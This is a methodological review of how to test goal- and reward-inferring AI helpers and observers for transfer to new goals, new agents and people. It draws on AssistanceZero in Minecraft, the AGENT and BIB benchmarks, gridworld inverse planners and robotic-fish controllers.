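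Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational produces poor helpers. However, training on Boltzmann-rational agents was safer than training on optimal ones in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds. The PPO model's speed could also explain part of Laidlaw and colleagues' result. It finishes 96% of a house in five minutes, which leaves its helper little to do and little time to practise inferring unfinished plans.

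The success of the piKL-trained helpers is weaker evidence of transfer. All six data-based models learned from the same five people, and each piKL model contains a BC model, so a helper trained with one and tested with another has fairly similar partners. Small differences in the table may also be noise. The margin of error is about 3 actions in tests with 1,000 houses, so it should be about 10 with 100.

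Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combined piKL model for their remaining experiments partly because of these results. They ran all evaluations on the test houses, so those houses weren't strictly held out from the choice of model. This probably matters little because there were only eight candidates.

### Sixteen people and three helpers

| Ingredient | Training | Test with simulated partners | Test with people |
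|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | CraftAssist training houses | CraftAssist test houses | CraftAssist test houses |
| Partner | One human model | The same model or another | 16 participants |
| World | Simulator | Simulator | Minecraft connected to the simulator |

Before involving participants, Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two imitation-based helpers, using the combined piKL model as the partner. The first helper learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict a builder's next action without seeing the goal, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. They made the second by training the first further to imitate the experienced human helper in their recordings, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

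| Helper | House completed | Partner's actions | Share built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Next-action prediction | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The SFT helper is a fairly weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings for it, but it had only nine recorded sessions of human help to imitate.

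In the human study, each of the 16 participants built a different test house five times. After a practice round alone, they built it alone, with the SFT helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player, in an order balanced across participants. They didn't know which helper they had. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, none of the helpers, including the human one, had seen these houses before.

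Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 ± 0.4 out of 5, compared with 1.7 ± 0.3 for the SFT helper and 4.0 ± 0.5 for the human expert (90% confidence intervals). Participants also needed significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided), though Laidlaw and colleagues show the size of the reduction only in a plot.

The expert is a useful reference because, like AssistanceZero, they had to infer the house without seeing the blueprint. The expert's higher rating suggests that participants' behaviour contained information AssistanceZero didn't use, although the expert may also be better at building. The study doesn't measure a transfer gap because it had no helper trained with live people for comparison.

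### When the partner reacts

A live partner changes what the helper observes. In one session, AssistanceZero built the walls one block too high. The participant broke one of the extra blocks, and the helper then broke the rest. A recorded builder would not have reacted to the mistake, so a test on recordings would miss the helper's ability to learn from a correction.

Mistakes can also compound. An incorrect block reduces the reward by one unit and takes another action to remove, and it may lead the partner to change course. *MindZero* (2026), which trains models to infer goals while helping, notes that helping towards the wrong goal too early can carry large penalties. In the cross-model tests, every helper increased the PPO partner's workload, from 389 actions to between 401 and 537. The partner may have been undoing the helpers' mistakes, or the helpers may have disrupted a builder that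 had only learned to work alone.

The simulated partners capture only some of these reactions. The piKL models plan as if the helper will do nothing, so they can't plan to leave work for it. A real person can outline a foundation and expect the helper to dig it out, as AssistanceZero did for one participant.

### Good help without inferring a goal

AssistanceZero's success might come partly from a tendency to complete common structures. A helper that fills in outlines, continues straight walls and finishes roofs would often be useful, whoever the builder was. If the next builder's houses followed the same patterns, this tendency would be a sensible prior rather than a shortcut. But the helper would fail with someone who wanted an unfinished roof or a wall with steps.

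The next-action helper's poor result doesn't rule this out, because that helper copies the actions a builder is likely to take next rather than completing the most likely house. A more informative test removed AssistanceZero's memory. The version without memory built −0.6% of the house, slightly worse than doing nothing, compared with 25.2% for the full version in the same test. So the current state of the building wasn't enough for that network, even though its input shows who last changed each block. But memory could help in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the helper infers intentions from past actions.

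The helper probably used both abilities when it corrected the high walls. Breaking a block is strong evidence that the person doesn't want it there, but extending this to the rest of the row relies on knowing that most walls have level tops. A sharper test would show the helper two identical half-built houses, one where the person never built above a certain height and one where they built higher and then removed the blocks. A helper that only completes houses would treat the two the same.

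People can also prefer a helper that makes no explicit inference about their goals. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained a coding assistant to complete only predictable text and leave important decisions to the programmer. Their method takes code that people wrote and keeps the longest continuation whose probability under a language model is above a set threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50% and the next four words have probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90% and 20%, the method keeps the first three, because their combined probability is 77% and the fourth would reduce it to 15%.

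In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. Predicting someone's code may still involve implicit inference about its purpose, but the method never represents a goal or a reward. An earlier paper, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), reached a similar result with simulated partners in a cooking game and a gridworld. Helpfulness ratings and saved actions are therefore weak evidence of reward inference unless the test includes goals that an assistant would get wrong by predicting the usual completion.

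### Goals from other sources

Testing AssistanceZero on buildings from another collection, such as bridges or houses that people designed for a different game, would show how much it depends on CraftAssist. The transfer gap could be measured by comparing its performance with that of a second helper trained on the new collection. None of the follow-up work described here includes this test, but several studies change the source of goals in other settings.

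The closest study is *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), in which people controlled a robot together with an assistance system that hadn't been told the possible tasks. In two scenes the system had a library of relevant skills. In a third, outside the training distribution, it had none, but its assistance improved over repeated interactions. This is promising evidence with live people, but the third scene both changed the tasks and removed the skill library, so it can't isolate the effect of new goals.

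*On the Strengths and Weaknesses of Data for Open-set Embodied Assistance* (2026) separates the changes more clearly. It trains an assistant on simulated players of a cooking game, then tests it on new kinds of mistakes and new task configurations. The assistant outperformed an earlier method in both tests, but the players it trained on were synthetic.

Participants in the Minecraft study also had a fixed house to copy, whereas people often change their minds. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a fixed set of goals. Its system, GOOD, keeps a changing list of possible goals in plain language, such as "vanilla cake for 12" and later "no dairy", and uses a language model to estimate which are most likely. In shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD followed users' wishes better than systems without explicit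 goal tracking, but language models played the users. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) combines what people say with what they do, and reports better results than GOOD or either source alone.

Simulated users may sometimes be adequate substitutes for real ones. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) scored four AI assistants on 36 tasks in which a partner carried out the assistant's instructions. Replacing one simulated partner with another changed an assistant's score by at most three tasks. The scores were also close to those with three human participants, which averaged between 21.3% and 42.6%. But following instructions leaves less room for personal habits than building a house does. In the Minecraft tests, where the helper had to interpret the partner's own choices, the human model used in training made a large difference.

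## Comparing the designs: what each result can and cannot show

GoalCycle3D and AssistanceZero tested their agents on human behaviour, but neither study trained an agent on that behaviour for comparison. Other cases include such a comparison but did not test on human behaviour. In the table below, "home" is the score of an observer trained on the test family, and "away" is the score on the same family of an observer trained on something else.

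| Case | What changed | Learner | Home | Away | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMnet (Rabinowitz and colleagues) | Agents: how evenly they spread their actions | Neural network | 0.15 nats | 1.33 nats | The prior dominates after one observed move |
| Supervised Reward Inference (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Tasks only, with the same kind of demonstrator | Transformer | 0.82 (gestures) | Not tested | The observer fits one kind of demonstrator |
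| Biased gridworlds (Shah and colleagues) | Agents: bias and noise | Learned planner | 91.4% | 8.5% | Noise does the damage, not bias |
| *AGENT* | Situations | ToMnet-G | 0.90 | 0.71 | Rules such as "expect the straightest path" |
| *AGENT* | Situations | BIPaCK | 0.96 | 0.94 | The designers built in the right planner |
| Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB) | Combinations of familiar situations | Several networks | Not tested | 26% to 81% (preferences) | Some networks had not learned the parts |
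| Constructed demonstrators | Behaviour model | Any observer | Mostly proofs | Mostly proofs | Some cases have no answer |
| ExploreToM | Source of the stories | 7-billion-parameter language model | 82.9% (Hi-ToM) | 37.1% | A shortcut in Hi-ToM inflates the home score |
| GoalCycle3D | Human movement | Reinforcement learning agent | Not tested | 0.85 | The agent copies a competent player |
| AssistanceZero | Model of the human partner | Helper | 170 actions | 208 actions | The fast training partner left little to practise on |

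Lower is better for ToMnet, whose figures are for ideal observers that the networks approximated, and for AssistanceZero. Because the units differ, it helps to calculate how much of the observer's advantage disappeared:

share lost = (home − away) / (home − baseline)

The baseline is the score without any training or inference, such as 0.5 for guessing on AGENT or 217 actions for partners who build alone. The share lost is 4% for BIPaCK, 48% for ToMnet-G, 81% for the AssistanceZero helper, 85% for ToMnet and 91% for the gridworld planner. It is above 100% for the language model, at 119%, because the model did worse on Hi-ToM after training on ExploreToM than with no training.

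Some of these pairs are among the worst in their studies. In the gridworlds, the same calculation gives only 15% for a planner trained on Boltzmann-rational agents and tested on optimal ones.

### Why inverse planning both transfers and collapses

Observers with a built-in planner did very well on AGENT and BIB. In the gridworlds, however, an exact planner that assumed optimal behaviour recovered 98.1% of the reward from optimal demonstrators and 8.7% from Boltzmann-rational ones. The tests changed different things, so these results don't necessarily conflict.

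Shah and colleagues write a planner as a function D(w, r), which takes a world w and a reward function r and returns a policy. An inverse planner looks for the r that makes D(w, r) match the observed behaviour. If a wall moves, w changes and the planner computes a new route without relearning anything. But if the demonstrator becomes careless, D itself is wrong, and the best-fitting r can be far from the true one. The gridworld experiment shows both effects. Every world had its own random layout, which did the exact planner little harm as long as the demonstrators planned as it assumed.

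*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* gives another example of the first effect. A Bayesian inverse planner had to predict which of 24 places a simulated pedestrian was heading for. Halfway along the path, it was right 34.8% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 39.8% of the time for new pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs about which places were open. All of them took nearly the shortest path, which is what the planner assumes.

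The harm from a wrong D also depends on how heavily the observer penalises a mismatch. BIPaCK makes the likelihood of a path proportional to e^(−0.2d), where d is the distance between the observed and planned paths. If a path is 5 units from the plan for one goal and 10 from the plan for another, the odds shift towards the first goal by a factor of only 2.7. A planner that assigns 99% probability to the better of two moves can shift the odds by a factor of 99 after a single careless step. BIPaCK may therefore tolerate some carelessness, but AGENT has no careless agents to test this. The Bayesian observer for BIB is more flexible than BIPaCK because it infers how efficient each agent is.

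### A train-by-test matrix

To separate the rival explanations, a tester could start with a matrix of scores. Let S(i, j) be the score of an observer trained on family i and tested on family j. The transfer gap is

G(i, j) = S(j, j) − S(i, j)

Many studies instead report S(i, i) − S(i, j), the difference between an observer's score on the family it was trained on and its score on another family. This mixes the loss from transfer with any difference in difficulty between the families. For example, the gridworld planner trained on Boltzmann-rational agents scored 90.7% on them and 74.5% on noisy sophisticated discounters, a drop of 16 points. But a planner trained on the discounters scored 98.8% on them, so the transfer gap is 24 points. The 16-point drop understates the loss from transfer because the discounters were easier to interpret for a planner trained on them than the Boltzmann-rational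 agents were for theirs.

A full design needs one matrix that varies the goals with the agents fixed, another that varies the agents with the goals fixed, and some tests that change both. It also needs observers trained on all families but one, because training on a variety of families may help even where training on any single family does not.

These observers should all train on the same number of tasks. AGENT's leave-one-type-out test didn't meet this condition. Shu and colleagues trained a separate model for each scenario, using only that scenario's remaining types rather than all 12 other types, so the ToMnet-G tested on one of the two cost-reward types had trained only on the other. When they left out a whole scenario, ToMnet-G still had the other three to learn from, which may be why it lost 19 points instead of 25. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with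 Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) avoids this problem in an image recognition experiment by making the training data more varied without increasing the training budget.

### An example with robotic fish

Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) built a matrix of this kind in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*. Their learner leads fish instead of inferring what they want, but the design would suit reward inference. They used four models of how a guppy responds to another fish: one that always swims after it, two sets of hand-written rules (one based on distance zones, the other on forces), and a neural network trained on recordings of guppies. For each model, they trained a controller for a robotic guppy to lead the simulated fish through a series of goal locations. They then ran every controller with every model.

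They measured the change in the number of goals reached with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which one set of results has to shift to match another. The distance was at most 1.22 goals with the model from training and between 7.90 and 47.54 with any other model. To check that this difference wasn't due to chance in training, they trained five more controllers per model with new random seeds. The variance between models was 134 times the variance between seeds.

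Finally, they ran the controllers with live guppies, in 18 trials of 15 minutes each:

| Fish model in training | Goals per trial in simulation | Goals per trial with live fish | Distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Neural network | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

The neural network has the smallest distance, but the controller trained on the forces model led live fish to the most goals. A small gap can accompany a low home score, so testers should report both. Hocke and colleagues compare each controller's results in two places to find out which fish model is most realistic. To calculate a transfer gap, they would also have needed a controller trained on live fish.

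### Removing and swapping the demonstrations

A tester can check whether an observer uses the demonstrations by withholding them or swapping them for another demonstrator's. The table below covers the earlier two-object rooms, where the preferred object is the nearer one 90% of the time. In the swapped run, the observer sees demonstrations from someone with the opposite preference but is still scored on how often it names the original demonstrator's favourite.

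| Observer | Normal | Demonstrations removed | Demonstrations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the nearer object | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Infers the preference, or guesses if it has no evidence | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Infers the preference, or names the nearer object if it has no evidence | 85% | 90% | 15% |

Removing the demonstrations makes the first and third observers look identical, although the third does infer preferences. Swapping in demonstrations from a demonstrator with a different preference distinguishes the two observers. The preference must differ because random swaps will often leave the right answer unchanged.

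Researchers can also make swaps inside a network. The main observer in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* has a separate output for a pedestrian's preference, which it uses to predict the destination. When the researchers replaced this output with a preference for one category of place, the predicted probability of that category rose by an average of 0.34. The prediction therefore depends on the estimated preference. The researchers would have to swap the recorded walks to show that the estimate depends on the pedestrian.

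### A reference planner and human judges

An explicit inverse planner with the right behaviour model shows roughly how much the demonstrations reveal, so it helps show whether a learned observer's score changed because the cases became easier or harder. In the pedestrian study, the learned observer was right 36.3% of the time halfway along the path on familiar pedestrians and beliefs, and 38.0% of the time when both were new. The inverse planner's score rose by more, from 34.8% to 39.8%, so the new cases were probably easier. The learned observer went from 1.5 points ahead of the planner to 1.8 points behind, which suggests a possible weakness in transfer that its raw scores alone would not show. With 480 episodes in each test, that change could be noise.

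The reference planner makes assumptions too, so a tester also needs people to judge the same cases. If several people independently give the intended answer, the evidence is probably sufficient for an observer with ordinary human expectations. People's errors are also informative. Across AGENT's trial types, BIPaCK's accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, while ToMnet-G's had a correlation of 0.06, although the two models had similar overall scores. This result is only suggestive, because with 13 trial types the 95% interval for BIPaCK's correlation runs from about 0 to 0.84.

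The combination of results can then narrow down the cause of a failure:

| Explanation | Home and away scores | Results of the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | High at home, at or below chance where the rule fails | Swapping the demonstrations changes little |
| Fitted prior | High at home, lower away | Predictions follow swapped demonstrations; a reference planner with the training population's prior makes similar errors |
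| Capacity limit | Low in both | The reference planner and people do well |
| Unanswerable item | Can be high at home and very low away | On a mixture of families, the reference planner and people do no better than chance |

ToMnet-G's results on AGENT's type 2.5, where the agent moves through a wall in the surprising video, fit the first row. The model ordered 5% of the video pairs correctly after training on the other types in the same scenario, and 85% after training on the other three scenarios instead. A lack of relevant training can't explain the low score, because the model did better without the most similar examples.

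A fitted prior over preferences usually loses influence as the observer sees more behaviour, but a fitted behaviour model may not. Testers should therefore vary the number of demonstrations and check whether the errors shrink.

Low scores across all conditions could reflect either a capacity limit or unsolvable items, unless the tester has checked that the items can be solved. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) formally verified that 300 household tasks, which require agents to keep track of what others know, were solvable. Seven leading models scored 0% on the harder tasks when they had to succeed on all three attempts, though they averaged 45% on direct questions about beliefs. Because the tasks were solvable, the 0% score was due to the models.

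### Families are the sample

A benchmark may contain thousands of episodes but only a few families. For a claim about new families, the sample size is the number of families. On *AGENT*, leaving out a scenario lowered ToMnet-G's accuracy by these amounts:

| Scenario left out | Home | Away | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preferences | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Action efficiency | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
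| Unobserved constraints | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Cost-reward trade-offs | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |

Across the four scenarios, the mean drop is 0.19, with a standard deviation of 0.094 and a standard error of 0.047 (0.094/√4). With only four values, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from about 0.04 to 0.34. This interval is an attempt to describe new scenarios. Using the 480 pairs of test videos as the sample would give a narrower interval, about 0.14 to 0.24, which would describe new videos from these same four scenarios.

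Even the wider interval understates the uncertainty. The formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from a larger set, but Shu and colleagues chose them because developmental psychologists had studied them. The four drops also aren't independent, since any two training sets share two scenarios.

ToMnet-G's performance dropped more than BIPaCK's in all four scenarios. If neither observer transferred better, one of them would still come out ahead in all four by chance one time in eight. A result this consistent would need at least six families to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If the drops vary as much as they do here, estimating the mean drop to within 0.05 would take about 16 families.

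Similar caution applies to the gridworlds. Shah and colleagues report an average of 67.0 ± 2.7% for the planner trained on optimal agents. That margin is about the standard error you would get if all 120 runs (12 kinds of demonstrator with 10 seeds each) were independent. But scores range from 7% to 88% across demonstrators and vary little between seeds, so it is safer to treat the 12 demonstrators as the sample, which gives a standard error of 8.8 points. *DGSAM* (2025), which tests image classifiers on unfamiliar types of image, reports variation across image types separately from variation between seeds, and studies of reward inference could do the same for demonstrators. When the test family is human behaviour, the sample size is likewise the number of people, and GoalCycle3D's recordings contain many steps from only one player.

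### Choosing a model without seeing the held-out family

Choosing among candidate networks by their scores on the held-out family inflates the final result. If 20 equally good networks each have a score with a standard error of two points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points above that network's true level on average. Choosing this way also favours any networks that happen to rely on regularities in the held-out family.

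The problem is well known in domain generalisation, where a model trains on several sources of data, called domains, and faces a new one in the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine training methods under three ways of choosing the model. One of their datasets consists of coloured digits, and the relationship between colour and label changes between domains. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method that looks for relationships that hold in every domain:

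| Data for choosing the model | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training domain, left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Examples from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM has a large advantage only when researchers use data from the test domain to choose the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited selecting models this way to 20 candidates per search and still don't consider it valid for benchmarks. On average across all seven datasets, no training method beat ordinary training by more than one point, whichever way they chose the model.

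*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) estimates that choosing the stage of training using only the training domains captured about 53% of the available gain in one setting and 26% in another. The available gain is what always picking the best stage for the test domain would have achieved.

No rule can remove this problem in general. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, prove that no rule based only on the training domains picks the best model for every possible test domain. Suppose one network interprets an unfamiliar walk as a preference for the left object, and another interprets it as a preference for the right. The first is better for a family where everyone walks that way and wants the left object, and the second is better if they want the right object. The training data are the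 same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the networks.

*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) defends selecting models on the test domain. It argues that the training domains give misleading guidance when the relationship between inputs and labels changes, and that developers can often label a few test examples. Both points are reasonable, and a developer about to deploy an assistant should use such examples. But a result obtained this way measures adaptation with a few labels, and testers should report it separately from transfer to an unseen family.

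Repeated testing causes the same problem more slowly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls benchmarking domain generalisation "contradictory", because each evaluation uses the domain that was supposed to be new. Researchers who read the published scores will design their next observer with those scores in mind, even if they never train on the test family.

A practical solution is to divide the families into separate groups for training, choosing the model and running a single final test. With seven families, for example, a team could train on five, choose on the sixth and test on the seventh, then rotate the roles. The team must choose the model again in each rotation, without carrying over settings picked after seeing the results. It should also keep a few families out of the rotation until the design is final.

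### When two generators really differ

Two agent generators can use different software and still belong to the same family. BIPaCK simulates in a different physics engine from the one that produced AGENT's videos, and it replaces every object with a sphere and every obstacle with blocks. It also searches for paths with a general planning algorithm, while AGENT's agents follow hand-written waypoints. Both programs are still built on the assumption that agents reach their goals efficiently, and that assumption accounts for much of BIPaCK's success. By contrast, the optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators in the gridworlds share a simulator, a planning algorithm and a team of authors, yet the transfer gap between them is 83 points in one direction.

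Testers should therefore judge independence mainly by behaviour. They can compare two planners' choices in the same worlds, and they can also check the transfer matrix. If the gap between two families is close to zero in both directions, they count as one family for that observer, however different their code is.

A small gap could also arise because both generators contain the same shortcut. If the preferred object is the nearer one in 90% of the rooms from each generator, the rule "always nearer" will be 90% accurate on both and show no gap. A tester can score simple rules on both generators and add cases in which any shared rule gives the wrong answer.

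Generators can differ greatly from one another without covering the range of real behaviour. The four fish models that Hocke and colleagues tested come from different research traditions, and controllers transferred badly between them. Yet all four overestimated how much time a fish spends facing the robot, produced too little variation between individuals, and lacked the long pauses of live guppies. An observer that had learned to handle all four models would still be unprepared for those pauses.

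Having different teams write the training and test families can help, because one team tends to repeat its own assumptions. The safest order is to freeze the observer before asking someone else to write the test family. AGENT and BIB are close to an independent pair, because different teams developed them. Training on one and testing on the other would be harder than either benchmark's own split, provided the observer received both in a common format. But the two teams drew on some of the same infant experiments, and nearly all their agents are efficient, so the benchmarks aren't fully independent.

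### New goals, new agents and people in one study

A limited search of recent preprints found no study that holds out families of both goals and agents and then tests the same observer on people, though one may exist. The closest studies each lack at least one part:

| Study | New family of goals | New family of agents | People | Infers goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* | No, new preferences over the same places | No, new beliefs but the same way of planning | No | Yes |
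| *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* | No | Yes, people instead of scripts | Yes | No, predicts actions |
| GoalCycle3D | No | Yes, a recorded player instead of scripts | One person | Unclear |
| AssistanceZero | No, new houses from the same collection | Yes, live partners instead of a model | 16 people | Yes |

The pedestrian study combines the most changes in one test, but the held-out beliefs may pose little challenge. Removing the part of the network that infers beliefs changed its accuracy at predicting destinations by less than one percentage point in tests with familiar beliefs. Stable accuracy with new beliefs is therefore weak evidence that belief inference transfers.

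*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* has the most thorough human comparison. The researchers wrote ten scripts for moving around a grid and handling coloured blocks, such as patrolling clockwise. Ten people acted out their own interpretation of each script without seeing the code. Another 25 watched 20 steps of someone's behaviour and predicted the next five. On average, the program-writing method predicted people's next action about as well as these judges did. It did better on repetitive patterns, such as moving up whenever possible and otherwise down, but much worse on some other scripts, including one with the explicit goal of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. An average over scripts can therefore hide a weakness in the cases that depend on inferring a goal.

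*AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models, which predict what will happen after an action, on behaviour directed at new goals. A wide range of models had difficulty, even though the individual states and actions had appeared in training in other combinations. A combined study of reward inference would need to report which parts of each new goal the observer had already seen. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether the observer failed to recognise the goal or failed to recombine familiar parts.
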